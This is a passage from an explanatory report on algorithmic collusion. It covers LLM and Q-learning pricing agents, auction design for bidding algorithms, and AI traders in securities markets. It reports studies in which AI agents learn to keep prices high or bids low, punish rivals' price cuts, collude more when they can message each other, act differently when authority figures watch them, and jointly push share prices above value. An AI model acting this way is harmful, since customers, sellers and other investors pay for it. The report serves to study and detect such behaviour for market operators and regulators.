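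The last column of the table shows the profit gain that the demand formula gives if both sellers charge the average price:

| Two sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both impatient (δ = 0) | $1.47 | about 0% | 0% |
| Both patient (δ = 0.95) | $1.80 | 22% | 91% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% | 49% |
| One sees rival's prices, one doesn't | $1.58 | 7% | 36% |
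| Larger and smaller model, both patient | $1.78 | 21% | 86% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile. Unequal patience and unequal data reduced prices substantially, as the theory predicts. But a price only 10% above the competitive level gave the sellers about half of the extra profit a monopolist could make.

Some of that profit may not come from collusion. In a typical run with unequal patience, the patient seller charged $1.65 and the impatient one $1.60. If the patient seller knows that its rival will always choose the most profitable reply for the current round, the demand formula puts the patient seller's best price at about $1.65 too, and the rival's best reply at $1.55. The patient seller then gains by leading prices upwards, even though it can't threaten the rival.

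Letting only one seller see its rival's prices led to a similar pattern. In the researchers' example, the seller that couldn't see its rival's prices stayed at $1.60, while the other tried higher prices, got no response and settled at $1.55. This fits the detection formula, in which the well-informed seller has the stronger reason to undercut because its rival can't notice. To test whether sellers need to see each other's prices, a market operator should hide them from both.

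The wording of an instruction about patience also seems to affect prices. Fish and colleagues told both agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, and prices hardly changed. An agent can follow that instruction and still have a discount factor far above the threshold of 0.39. Keppo and colleagues used a discount factor of zero, which gives future profit no value.

When the two models differed in size, prices took more than twice as long to settle (458 rounds instead of 195) but ended nearly as high, so the difference gave customers almost no protection. In a typical run, the larger model kept its price steady and the smaller one, with 14 billion parameters, gradually moved its price toward it. Both models came from the same family, however, so the result is weak evidence about models from different companies.

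Prices stayed lower when an LLM agent faced a Q-learning agent that had first learned to price against another Q-learning agent. The two never settled on a stable price in 1,000 rounds. The lower of their two final prices averaged $1.51 (2% above the competitive level) when the Q-learning agent had stopped learning, and $1.58 (8% above) when it continued to learn. Typical prices may have been somewhat higher, because these figures leave out the higher of the two prices. A thousand rounds is also a short time for Q-learning, and Friedrich and colleagues cite work in which collusive agents competed when they first met new opponents but then learned to collude again.

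Adding sellers reduced prices only from the fourth seller on. Keppo and colleagues report prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. But these percentages compare every market with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The demand formula gives a lower competitive price for each additional seller:

| Sellers | Price in the experiment | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Above competitive price |
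|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 15% |

Measured against the right benchmark, four sellers kept prices as far above the competitive level as two did. Five sellers did not reach a stable price within 1,000 rounds, but even the lowest of their final prices was about 15% above the competitive level. The three sellers charged $2.00, exactly what a monopolist would. That may be partly luck, since separate copies of a model might choose the same round number without calculating anything.

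The researchers repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini, using five runs per condition. Prices changed in the same direction as before, but their levels were strange. Two patient agents charged $2.31, so far above the monopoly price that each would earn only about $24, hardly more than under competition. With one patient and one impatient agent, the average price was $2.00, which would give the two sellers nearly the full monopoly profit. Pairing different agents therefore lowered the price but raised the sellers' combined profit. Two impatient agents charged $1.05, just above cost and well below the competitive price of $1.47. A supervisor who looks only at prices could mistake such pricing errors for strong collusion or strong competition.

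### What limited stock changes

All these experiments assume that a seller can serve every customer it attracts. In the first section's example, two sellers with a cost of $6 compete for 100 buyers and can charge $9 or $10. Limited stock reduces what a seller gains by undercutting:

| Stock of each seller per round | Profit from undercutting | Profit if both charge $10 | Profit if both charge $9 | Discount factor needed |
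|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $300 | $200 | $150 | 0.67 |
| 80 | $240 | $200 | $150 | 0.44 |
| 70 | $210 | $200 | $150 | 0.17 |
| 60 | $180 | $200 | $150 | No collusion needed |

In the last row, $10 has become the competitive price. Even if the rival charges $9, a seller earns more by charging $10, because it can sell to the 40 buyers the rival can't supply and earn $160.

Limited stock also weakens punishment. Suppose seller A has 100 units, seller B has 30, each unit costs $6 to supply, and 100 buyers want one unit each. If both charge $10, B sells out and A earns a profit of $280 from the other 70 buyers. A can earn $300 by cutting its price to $9. If B then charges $9 too, A can return to $10 and again earn $280 from the buyers B can't serve. B's response leaves A no worse off than before the cut, so even a very patient A has a reason to undercut.

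Friedrich and colleagues studied a market modelled on airline tickets. Two sellers each had a fixed stock to sell within 20 rounds, after which anything left was worthless. With plenty of stock, the competitive price was $1.47. With stock for 440 of every 1,000 potential customers per round, it was $1.69, and with stock for 365 it equalled the monopoly price of about $1.92. A supervisor who overlooked the limited stock and compared $1.69 with $1.47 would wrongly suspect collusion.

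In theory, the deadline makes collusion impossible. Neither seller can punish a price cut made in the last round, so both should compete then. Since they would compete in the last round anyway, a cut in the second-to-last round brings no extra punishment, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

With stock for 440 customers, PPO agents averaged 0.43 on a collusion index that runs from 0 for competition to 1 for monopoly. Agents that used deep Q-learning, which replaces Q-learning's table of estimates with a neural network, averaged 0.23. The deep Q-learning agents raised prices together early in the selling period and undercut each other near its end. Longer selling periods led to more collusion, which is consistent with agents having more time to punish a price cut.

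The researchers also forced one of the deep Q-learning agents to cut its price. The rival reacted only slightly, and both soon returned to high prices. The agent that cut broke even over the whole period and its rival lost 0.2%. This is weaker evidence of punishment than Calvano's, since a seller that loses nothing by cutting its price has little reason to keep it high. In other tests, however, the agents responded to a rival's lower price by charging less, and they responded more strongly near the deadline.

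Smaller stocks made the agents behave more competitively. That didn't necessarily help customers, because scarcity had already raised the competitive price. When stock is small, a supervisor can learn more from whether sellers leave goods unsold than from the price alone. Sellers have a good reason to charge more when they have to turn buyers away, but not when they hold back goods they could sell profitably at a lower price.

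### Evidence from German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market is a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and three co-authors. According to Friedrich and colleagues, the study found that margins rose 38% after stations adopted pricing algorithms. The margin is only the part of the price that the station keeps after paying for the fuel. If the margin is 8 cents on a litre that sells for €1.40, a 38% rise adds about 3 cents, or about 2% of the price.

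According to Keppo and colleagues, margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted the software. If the software only helped stations estimate demand or react to costs, a station should have gained from it even when its neighbours did not use it. The result suggests that stations compete less when they all use algorithms.

The evidence from fuel stations can't show how the algorithms weakened competition. The algorithms may have learned to punish price cuts, or stations may have used similar software that responded to the same costs and demand in the same way. Quick reactions alone could also have weakened competition. If a neighbour's software matches every price cut within minutes, the cut attracts few additional drivers, and a station has little reason to make it.

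Assad and her co-authors had no list of stations that used algorithms, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices, such as more frequent price changes. Some stations may have changed their behaviour for other reasons. Stations also choose when to adopt, and may do so when they expect margins to rise anyway. To reduce this second problem, the researchers used adoption by the rest of a station's brand to predict whether the station itself would adopt, since a decision at headquarters is less likely to reflect local conditions at one station.

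Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and others that found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This finding has the same problem, because firms that are already gaining market power may be more likely to buy such software. Neither study concerns LLM agents, although Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have begun to use generative AI in pricing.

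A field version of Calvano's test would be more direct. A few stations could cut their prices at random times, and researchers could record how quickly and how far their neighbours followed, and whether prices later returned to their old level. Random timing would help separate the neighbours' reactions from the effects of fuel costs that change for everyone. An immediate response could still be ordinary competition, and would suggest punishment only if it went beyond what was profitable in the short run.

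## Choosing an auction format for bidding algorithms

When algorithms bid for goods instead of pricing them, collusion hurts the seller, but the seller also sets the auction rules. It can choose how much the winner pays, what it tells bidders after each auction, the reserve price (the lowest bid it accepts) and, to some extent, how many bidders take part. These choices matter most in markets such as online advertising, where algorithms meet thousands of times a day and have time to learn from one another's bids, unlike in a one-off sale of consoles.

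In textbook theory, a seller has little reason to prefer either a first-price or a second-price auction. The two bidders from the first section have values anywhere between $0 and $10. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the lower of the two values, which averages $3.33. In a first-price auction, the winner pays half its own value. The higher value averages $6.67, so the price again averages $3.33. Economists call this revenue equivalence. It assumes that bidders maximise profit and that they have found the equilibrium. Both assumptions may fail for bidding algorithms.

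### Two Q-learning bidders

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two Q-learning agents bid repeatedly for an item worth 1 to each of them. The agents could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Each kept one estimate per possible bid and remembered nothing else about earlier auctions. After an auction, an agent learned only whether it had won and what it had earned. It bid at random in 2.5% of auctions at first, and gradually less often after that. Banchio and Skrzypacz made 1,000 runs of 1,000,000 auctions for each format.

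The competitive benchmark is a bid of about 0.95 in both formats, because a bidder gains by outbidding its rival as long as there is profit left. In second-price auctions, both agents ended up bidding 0.95. In first-price auctions, the agents also ended up with equal bids, but these were much lower and varied widely from run to run. The seller earned 0.24 on average in these auctions, about a quarter of the competitive revenue.

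The theory of collusion does not predict this gap. The patience that two bidders need to keep their bids at the minimum is almost the same in both formats, and taking turns is easier in a second-price auction. The bidder whose turn it is bids 0.95, the other bids 0.05, and the winner pays only 0.05. A rival that breaks the arrangement has to match the bid of 0.95, so it gains almost nothing. But agents without memory can't take turns or punish each other, so the low bids in this experiment are closer to spurious collusion.

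### Why first-price bids return to low levels

Suppose both agents bid 0.2. Each wins half the auctions and earns 0.8 when it wins, or 0.40 on average. The table shows what one agent earns if it changes its bid while the other stays at 0.2:

| New bid | Earnings in a first-price auction | Earnings in a second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
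| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

In the first-price auction, only bids between 0.2 and 0.6 are an improvement, and the best one is a single increment higher. Banchio and Skrzypacz explain what follows:

1. One agent discovers that 0.25 earns more and switches to it.
2. The other agent now loses every auction at 0.2, so its estimate for that bid falls until it tries others.
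3. When it reaches 0.25, the two share the wins again, but each now earns 0.375, less than the 0.40 they earned before.
4. Their estimates for 0.25 fall, and both try lower bids again. If they do so at about the same time, they are back at 0.2.

In the second-price auction, the agent that switches in step 1 earns 0.80 with any higher bid, so 0.25 has no advantage over the others. It might settle at 0.70. The other agent must then bid at least 0.70 to win anything, so the next time their bids match, both are high. Repeating this process raises both bids to 0.95.

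The researchers also tested other explanations. Bidding one's true value is always the best strategy in a second-price auction, which might make it easier to learn. But when the winner paid a weighted average of the two bids, which removes this property, agents still bid competitively as long as the second-highest bid had enough weight. Limiting agents' exploration to neighbouring bids, so that both formats offered one profitable and one unprofitable change, also made little difference. When agents started at 0.4, second-price bids rose to the competitive level and first-price bids stayed low. Only an artificial push towards low bids during exploration produced low bids in both formats, which supports the explanation above without proving it.

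### What to tell bidders after the auction

An agent that is given the lowest bid that would have won can calculate what each of its possible bids would have earned and update all its estimates at once. After both agents have moved from 0.20 to 0.25, it calculates that 0.20 would now earn nothing, so it has no reason to go back, and that 0.30 would have earned 0.70. The agents therefore keep outbidding each other in small steps. In 500 runs with this information, Banchio and Skrzypacz found first-price bids close to the competitive level. Google began giving bidders the lowest bid that would have won in 2019, when its display advertising exchange switched from second-price to first-price auctions.

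The remedy works only if the algorithms use the figure in this way. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that more sophisticated bidders could store recent bids and use them to sustain collusion, for example by taking turns.

The simulations in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2026) give reason for caution, because letting algorithms use the previous winning bid raised revenue in some settings and lowered it in others. Rawat ran six sets of simulations, each varying several features of the market and the algorithms together. In one set, Q-learning agents always valued the item at 1, and in some simulations they could base their bids on the previous winning bid. Rawat estimates that this raised revenue by about 0.08 without a reserve price and made almost no difference with one. In another set, where values changed from auction to auction, the same information lowered revenue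 by an estimated 0.10, or about 22% of the average.

Rawat's results also conflict with Banchio and Skrzypacz's on updating. In Rawat's first-price auctions with constant values, agents that updated all their estimates at once paid about 0.035 less, not more, than agents that updated only the estimate for the bid they had made. Rawat's agents began with completely random bids and kept experimenting for 90% of the run, so those that updated one estimate at a time may rarely have become stuck at low bids. A seller therefore can't tell whether publishing the number will help without knowing how the bidders' software uses it.

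### Reserve prices and extra bidders

A reserve price limits how low bids can go, but it can also give bidders a point to settle on. With a reserve of 0.2, Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price agents bid somewhat more than without one, mainly because the lowest bids could no longer win. Agents could use those bids to sit out, which made it easier to coordinate near the reserve. Adding negative bids to an auction without a reserve had the same effect. Agents never ended up using the negative bids, but they settled more often on the lowest positive bid, 0.05. Without such options, a bid of 0.05 hardly ever wins while the rival is still experimenting, so agents abandon it early, which explains why average revenue was 0.24 and not lower.

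In Rawat's simulations with constant values, a reserve of 0.5 raised revenue by about 0.05, or 6%. When values varied and bidders used Thompson sampling, a learning method described below, a reserve of 0.3 lowered revenue by about 0.10, or 19%. In theory, a reserve of 0.3 should instead raise equilibrium revenue from 0.33 to 0.39 for two bidders with independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Bidders with values just above the reserve earn very little when they win, so perhaps some of them learned not to make valid bids.

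Additional bidders helped more reliably. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that low bids were harder to sustain in first-price auctions with three Q-learning agents, although low bids returned when the discount factor rose from 0.99 to 0.999. The researchers also added an outside bidder that bid at random between 0 and 1. Two colluding agents would do best against it by each bidding 0.50, but the agents mostly bid 0.60 or 0.65.

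### Other algorithms and other goals

The low first-price bids depend heavily on the algorithm and its settings. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced the low bids with Banchio and Skrzypacz's settings, then varied those settings. In the original setup, agents started with estimates higher than any bid could earn, which encouraged them to try every bid. When the estimates started at zero and the agents never stopped experimenting, bids rose to the competitive level. Bids also came close to that level when the discount factor was 0.25 instead of 0.99.

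Bids were also higher when the two agents used different settings or different algorithms. One of the other algorithms was Exp3, which favours bids that have earned more but keeps trying all of them. Two Exp3 agents quickly reached the competitive level, and a Q-learning agent facing an Exp3 agent reached it more slowly. A few combinations of Q-learning with other simple algorithms still led to low bids. Bichler and colleagues conclude that collusion is the exception, and that it is even less likely in real advertising markets, where conditions keep changing.

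That conclusion may be too optimistic for some sellers. Many advertisers use the auction platform's own bidding tool or buy one from the same few suppliers. Identical agents with identical settings are therefore common, and a supplier's choice of starting values could affect revenue across a whole market.

Bichler and colleagues also show that first-price revenue can be low even when bidders are competing. Advertisers often give a fixed budget to a specialist firm and judge it by return on investment, which is (value − price)/price. This measure strongly rewards buying at low prices, since an item worth 1 brings a return of 3 at a price of 0.25 but only 1 at a price of 0.50. A firm judged this way should still bid its true value in a second-price auction. In a first-price auction against one similar rival, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a reserve of 0.05, a firm with a value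 of 1 bids only 0.25 in equilibrium, while a profit-maximising bidder would bid 0.50.

By the study's formulas, expected revenue with two bidders that maximise return on investment is about 0.18 in a first-price auction and 0.34 in a second-price auction, so the first-price auction earns 45% less. The gap falls to about 22% with three bidders and 11% with four. A bidder that maximises return on investment behaves roughly like a profit maximiser that faces one rival fewer. A seller that compared these bids with the usual benchmark would therefore suspect collusion, even though each bidder was only maximising its own return in a single auction.

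### When the better format changes

Rawat's six sets of simulations compare more kinds of bidder. Two used Q-learning. Two used contextual bandits, algorithms that estimate what each bid will earn from what the bidder currently knows, such as its own value, but do not plan ahead. The two versions, LinUCB and Thompson sampling, differ in how they experiment. The last two sets used budget pacing, with two different methods of adjusting bids to the budget. The table shows revenue per auction for the learning algorithms and per 1,000 auctions for budget pacing:

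| Bidders | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue | First-price advantage | Gain from four bidders instead of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, constant values | 0.819 | 0.813 | +0.8% | 21% |
| Q-learning, varying values | 0.432 | 0.486 | −11.0% | 24% |
| LinUCB | 0.411 | 0.507 | −19.0% | 57% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.486 | 0.532 | −8.7% | 21% |
| Budget pacing, first method | 4,441 | 4,073 | +9.0% | 54% |
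| Budget pacing, second method | 4,109 | 3,193 | +28.7% | 37% |

The last column gives the gain as a percentage of average revenue. When values vary, part of the gain is unrelated to the algorithms, because the highest of four values is usually above the highest of two, so revenue would rise even in equilibrium. With constant values, the item is always worth 1, so the 21% gain must come mainly from less suppression of bids.

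Budget size mattered even more under budget pacing. Rawat compared tight budgets, equal to a quarter of the expected value of all the items on sale, with loose ones four times as large. Loose budgets raised revenue by 94% of the average with one pacing method and 72% with the other.

Rawat concludes that market conditions matter far more than the settings of the algorithms. This holds for most settings, including the learning rate, but not all. In the simulations with constant values, raising the discount factor from 0 to 0.95 lowered revenue by about 0.09, or 11%. Only the number of bidders had a larger effect, yet Rawat lists the discount factor among the negligible settings. With the first pacing method, changing the bidders' goal changed revenue by two thirds of the average. The comparison also depends on how far Rawat varied each factor, and doubling the number of bidders is a large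 change that few sellers can make at will.

The near-tie in the first row combines two opposite effects. Rawat's estimates imply that the first-price format earned about 0.06 more than the second-price format with two bidders and about 0.05 less with four. Ignoring smaller interactions, they imply a second-price advantage of only about 0.02 for two patient agents that update only the bid they made. That case is the closest to the one studied by Banchio and Skrzypacz, who found an advantage of 0.71. The two studies differ in how the agents start, how long they experiment and how many auctions they play, so the large gap between formats seems to come from particular learning agents rather than from first-price auctions in general.

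### Budget pacing that looks like collusion

Budget pacing keeps bids below bidders' values, which an outsider could easily mistake for collusion. Applying the usual remedy for collusion would then cost the seller money.

A website sells 1,000 advertising slots a day, half of them seen by cyclists and half by hikers. A bicycle maker values a cyclist slot at $3 and a hiker slot at $1. A boot maker values a cyclist slot at $1 and a hiker slot at $3. Each company has $750 a day to spend and wants to win as much value as possible. Each company's software scales all its bids by one multiplier, which cannot exceed 1.

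In a first-price auction, both multipliers settle at 0.5. The bicycle maker bids $1.50 for cyclist slots and $0.50 for hiker slots. It wins the 500 cyclist slots and spends exactly $750. The boot maker does the same with the hikers, so the website earns $1,500. Both companies spend their entire budgets, so neither is holding back. Someone studying the bids might think otherwise, because each company offers half of what the slots are worth to it, month after month, and leaves half of the market to the other.

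Suppose the website suspects collusion and switches to second-price auctions, as Banchio and Skrzypacz's result would suggest. The bicycle maker now pays the boot maker's bid, at most $1, for each cyclist slot. Both multipliers rise to 1, but each company pays only $500 for its 500 slots and has $250 left. The website's revenue falls by a third, to $1,000.

| Daily budget of each company | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue |
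|---|---|---|
| $400 | $800 | $800 |
| $750 | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| $1,500 | $3,000 | $1,000 |

With very tight budgets, the companies spend all their money in either format. The first-price format earns more only when they would leave money unspent under the second-price rule. Rawat's simulations fit this pattern. With the second pacing method, the first-price advantage was about 130 per 1,000 auctions when budgets were tight and 1,700 when they were loose. With the first method, nearly all of the advantage came from bidders that cared about the money they kept. Bidders that wanted only to win as much value as possible paid about the same in both formats. Unlike the companies in the example, they could bid more than an item was worth to them, so they could still spend their budgets under a second-price rule.

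Publishing the lowest winning bid could also backfire here. The bicycle maker would learn that it pays $1.50 for slots it could win for little more than $0.50. Software that used this information would cut its bids and might leave part of the budget unspent.

A change in budgets helps distinguish the two cases. If an advertiser's budget rises by 10% and its bids soon rise too, the budget was probably limiting them. Learning agents without a binding budget would have no reason to react. A platform that supplies the bidding tool can check its own records for this pattern and for whether advertisers spend their full budgets. Other sellers may have to ask advertisers for this information.

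### LLM bidders

Neither the Q-learning explanation nor budget pacing fits an agent that reads a prompt and a list of past results. Fish and colleagues extended their pricing experiments to first-price auctions and found similar results with LLM bidders, with low bids as the counterpart of high prices.

LLM bidders may collude for a different reason than Q-learning agents. An LLM bidder might avoid raising its bid because that could start a bidding war, just as the LLM pricing agents tried to avoid a price war. It could then take a published winning bid as a sign that a rival had raised its bid, so publishing winning bids, which made Q-learning agents compete, might help LLM bidders collude. A seller would have to test this with the models its bidders use now. GPT-4, the model in Fish and colleagues' main pricing experiments, dates from 2023, and their later check with GPT-5.2 is not direct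 evidence of how newer models bid.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal and colleagues, July 2025) studied LLM agents acting as sellers in a continuous double auction, where buyers and sellers can post and accept offers at any time, as in a stock exchange's order book. Sellers colluded more when they could message one another. Their tendency to collude also varied by model and changed when authority figures watched them or pressed them with urgent demands. The models are now more than a year old, so their exact ranking is of little use. The more useful lesson for a market operator is that test prompts should include the kind of pressure that agents' real owners apply, such as a sales target due by the end of the day. An operator can also block messages within its own market, but not agents' email.

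### From simulation to a decision

The better format depends on the bidders, so a seller should find out who they are before comparing formats. Rawat recommends a similar order for any market where algorithms may be suppressing bids.

1. Identify the bidding technology. The seller needs to know what share of spending comes from budget pacing, learning algorithms and LLM agents, how many bidders use the same tool, and whether they pursue profit, return on investment or the full use of a budget. Interviews with a few large suppliers of bidding software may cover most of the market.

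2. Simulate the current format with that mix of bidders, using realistic values and budgets. Learning agents should start from several different initial estimates, because Bichler and colleagues found that these alone can decide whether bids end up low. The benchmark has to reflect the bidders' real goals and budgets. If the simulation can't reproduce the general pattern of bids in the seller's own records, its results for other formats deserve little trust.

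3. Vary the format, the information after each auction, the number of bidders and the reserve price. Two options for each make 16 combinations. It is worth running all 16, several times each, because changing one feature at a time can miss reversals like the one between two and four bidders in Rawat's simulations. Some runs should include bidders that remember published bids and can use them against a rival.

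4. Choose a format only if it does better across the mixes of bidders that the seller considers likely. If the ranking changes from one plausible mix to another, the seller will probably gain more from attracting additional bidders than from switching.

5. Try the new format on part of the market before adopting it everywhere. If bidders have budgets, the trial should not simply assign some slots to each format, because money saved in second-price auctions can flow into the first-price ones and exaggerate the difference. It is better to separate groups of advertisers that rarely compete with one another and give each group a single format. The trial also has to run long enough for the algorithms to adapt, since bids in the first few days may still reflect the old rules.

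## Collusion among AI traders in securities markets

Traders with private information about a share can collude by trading less, just as sellers collude by charging more and bidders by offering less. Each order from an informed trader moves the price towards the true value, which leaves less profit for rivals with the same information. If they all trade less, they earn more in total, but other investors trade at prices further from the true value.

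### Competing and colluding on the same information

The standard model of trading on private information is Albert Kyle's 1985 model. In it, informed traders know what a share is worth, while noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as a need for cash. A market maker sees only the total of all orders, so it can't tell who is informed. It raises the price when buy orders exceed sell orders, because some of the buyers probably know the share is worth more.

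Suppose a share is worth $100 on average, and the market maker adds 1 cent to the price for each share of net purchases. Two traders know that the share is worth $112 today. Noise traders' purchases and sales cancel out on average. If the informed traders order x₁ and x₂ shares, the first expects a profit of

x₁ × [12 − 0.01 × (x₁ + x₂)]

For any x₂, this is highest when x₁ = (1,200 − x₂)/2. In the Nash equilibrium both traders follow this rule and order 400 shares each. Their joint profit is highest if they order only 600 shares in total.

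| | Orders | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 400 and 400 | $108.00 | $1,600 each |
| Both hold back | 300 and 300 | $106.00 | $1,800 each |
| One breaks ranks | 450 and 300 | $107.50 | $2,025 and $1,350 |

A trader that stops colluding gains $225 once. If the other trader then competes permanently, the first loses $200 in every later round. By the same condition as for pricing agents, continuing to collude is at least as profitable as defecting if the discount factor is at least 225/425, or about 0.53.

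Under collusion, the price moves only half the way from $100 to $112 instead of two thirds, so people who sell receive $106 instead of $108 for a share worth $112. In Kyle's full model, the market maker also adapts to how the informed traders behave. The model's formulas imply that each order moves the price about 6% more when two traders collude, so noise traders also pay more to trade.

### Punishment after a suspicious price

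In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) replaced the informed traders with Q-learning agents. In each round, two agents traded a new asset that paid out its value at the end, like an option about to expire. The agents knew this value, remembered the previous round's value and price, and chose among 15 order sizes. The researchers also added investors who ignored news and bought more when the price was low. They ran each setting 1,000 times, and each run lasted until neither agent had changed its strategy for a million rounds.

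They measured collusion by the profit gain used in the studies of pricing agents, which is 0 for competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. With little noise and many investors who ignored news, it averaged about 0.75. Profits were only about 10% above the competitive level, because a perfect cartel of two earns 12.5% more than two competitors ($1,800 instead of $1,600 in the example). Nearly all of the agents' profit came from the investors who ignored news.

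To find out what kept the agents from competing, the researchers unexpectedly changed the noise traders' orders in one round, so that the price moved as if an agent had traded too much. The agents did not react to a change equal to 0.25% of an agent's usual order. After changes of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%, both agents traded more aggressively in the next round, by similar amounts in all three cases, and slightly more aggressively in the round after that. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy, in which a price beyond some threshold sets off punishment whether or not anybody has cheated. When the researchers removed the previous price from the agents' memory, the profit gain fell to zero, which is strong evidence that punishment had sustained the gain.

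The agents reached this behaviour without reasoning about each other. While both still traded mostly at random, large orders earned more, so both began to trade aggressively. Their profits then fell, and so did the value they assigned to large orders. Eventually they rated small orders higher in rounds that followed a modest price move. When both agents chose small orders, the next price move was modest too, which reinforced that choice. After a large price move, large orders remained the better choice.

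Noise makes such punishment unworkable. In the example, a price of $107.50 instead of $106 could mean that one trader ordered 450 shares instead of 300, or that noise traders bought 150 more shares than they sold. If noise traders' net orders rarely exceed 20 shares, the first explanation is almost certain. If they often exceed 1,000, the price is nearly useless for telling which happened.

Dou and colleagues also prove that price triggers can't work if the market maker cares about little except setting an accurate price. Informed traders can profit in such a market only by hiding among noise traders, so they trade less when there is less noise. In Kyle's model, the combined orders of two competing traders always have twice the variance of the noise, and a cartel's orders have the same variance as the noise. Reducing the noise therefore doesn't make cheating easier to spot.

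The simulations support this result less well than the proof does. When few investors ignored news, punishment disappeared even at the lowest noise level tested in that market. But by the paper's pricing formula, the market maker in that simulation gave its estimate of the asset's value a weight of only 0.4%. The agents' orders were also about 100 times smaller than in the other market, while the noise was the same. The higher proportion of noise could by itself explain why punishment disappeared.

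### Agents that learn to avoid large orders

As noise increased, the profit gain fell and then rose. At high noise levels, an agent did not react when the researchers forced its rival to trade more, so the agents were not punishing each other. Dou and colleagues attribute the high profits to a learning error.

Suppose noise traders in the example buy or sell 1,000 shares, with equal probability, while the rival orders 400:

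| Agent's order | Profit if noise traders buy | Profit if noise traders sell | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −$2,400 | $5,600 | $1,600 |
| 300 | −$1,500 | $4,500 | $1,500 |

The larger order earns more on average, but its results vary more. After several losses, an agent may therefore stop ordering 400 shares and rarely find out that this was a mistake. The hot stove effect similarly led Q-learning investors to leave a sound fund.

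Both agents tend to err towards smaller orders, which raises their joint profit. In the terms used for pricing agents, this is spurious collusion. Dou and colleagues call collusion through punishment "artificial intelligence" and collusion through learning error "artificial stupidity". More patient agents colluded more when they relied on punishment, but patience made little difference to the learning error. Adding agents, up to nine in total, reduced the profit gain under both mechanisms, although with low noise the decline began only at around four agents.

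The damage to the market was similar in both cases. The researchers measured how informative prices were by dividing the variance of informed orders by the variance of noise. If two traders cut their total order from 800 shares to 600, as in the example, this measure falls by 44%. Liquidity also fell, meaning that the market maker absorbed more of each random order. Limiting agents' memory might prevent punishment, but the researchers warn that it could make the learning error worse.

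### Market makers that stop undercutting

Market makers can also earn too much if their own software learns badly. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) had two Q-learning agents quote prices to a million clients, one at a time. They repeated this 1,000 times per setting. Each client wanted one share and bought at the lower quote if it was below the client's own valuation. The agents didn't know the share's value. They also had no memory of earlier prices, so they could not punish each other.

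The competitive benchmark in this market, from a 1985 model by Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom, is the average value of the shares that clients buy. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth $90 or $110, and clients buy a quarter of the time when it is worth $90 and three quarters of the time when it is worth $110. The shares sold are worth $105 on average, so a market maker that charged $100, the average value of all shares, would lose money.

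The agents learned to charge more when clients knew more than they did. But they usually settled on the same quote, well above the benchmark. Colliard and colleagues say this is because a single sale is weak evidence of whether undercutting is profitable.

Suppose both agents charge $107 and one cuts its price to $106.90. It now serves every buyer instead of half of them, so its average profit nearly doubles. Yet it loses $3.10 on three out of four sales and earns $16.90 on the fourth, so an agent that tries the lower price only a few times may easily conclude that it was a mistake. The benefit of undercutting becomes harder to detect as prices approach $105. At $107 the cut adds $0.90 to the average profit per buyer, but at $105.50 the same 10-cent cut adds only $0.15, while the results of individual sales vary just as much. Because the agents experiment less over time, they stop cutting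 prices before they reach the competitive price.

This explanation accounts for several odd results. The markup over the benchmark was larger when clients had no better information than the agents, because profits from individual sales then varied more. A third or fourth agent brought prices closer to the benchmark, even though two should be enough to reach it in theory. Colliard and colleagues note that a 2019 study of Canadian shares by Brogaard and Garriott found a similar effect when high-frequency market makers entered. Smaller price steps sometimes raised quotes, because the agents had to divide their experiments among more prices.

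Firms may have little reason to fix the problem by letting their agents experiment for longer. In a further test, firms could choose how much their agents experimented, and none gained by changing the original settings. Experiments are costly, and an agent that learns to undercut earns more only until its rival's agent lowers its price too. The *Review of Financial Studies* published the study in 2026, and Colliard concludes in a summary, *AI trading algorithms can make markets less competitive*, that more automation can leave investors paying more.

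### Agents that plan ahead

Colluding agents can also move prices too far instead of too little. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies this in a simulated market that includes investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, as well as arbitrageurs, who have limited means to trade against wrong prices. The business school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, presented the research in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026).

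The informed agents use a more advanced form of Q-learning that helps them anticipate how their trades will change later conditions. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a paper for a European Central Bank forum, reports that these agents learned to amplify a rise in an asset's value. They bought together, pushed the price above the true value and then sold gradually as the price came back down. Agents with ordinary Q-learning did not do this.

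Suppose a share's value rises from $100 to $104. Two agents buy at an average of $103, and the rising price attracts other buyers, who push it to $110. The agents sell at an average of $107 as the price falls back to $104, earning $4 a share, mostly from people who bought near the top. If one agent sells early, it gets a better price but the other has to sell in a falling market, so the plan requires both to wait. Goldstein writes that the mechanism somewhat resembles price-trigger punishment but is more complex.

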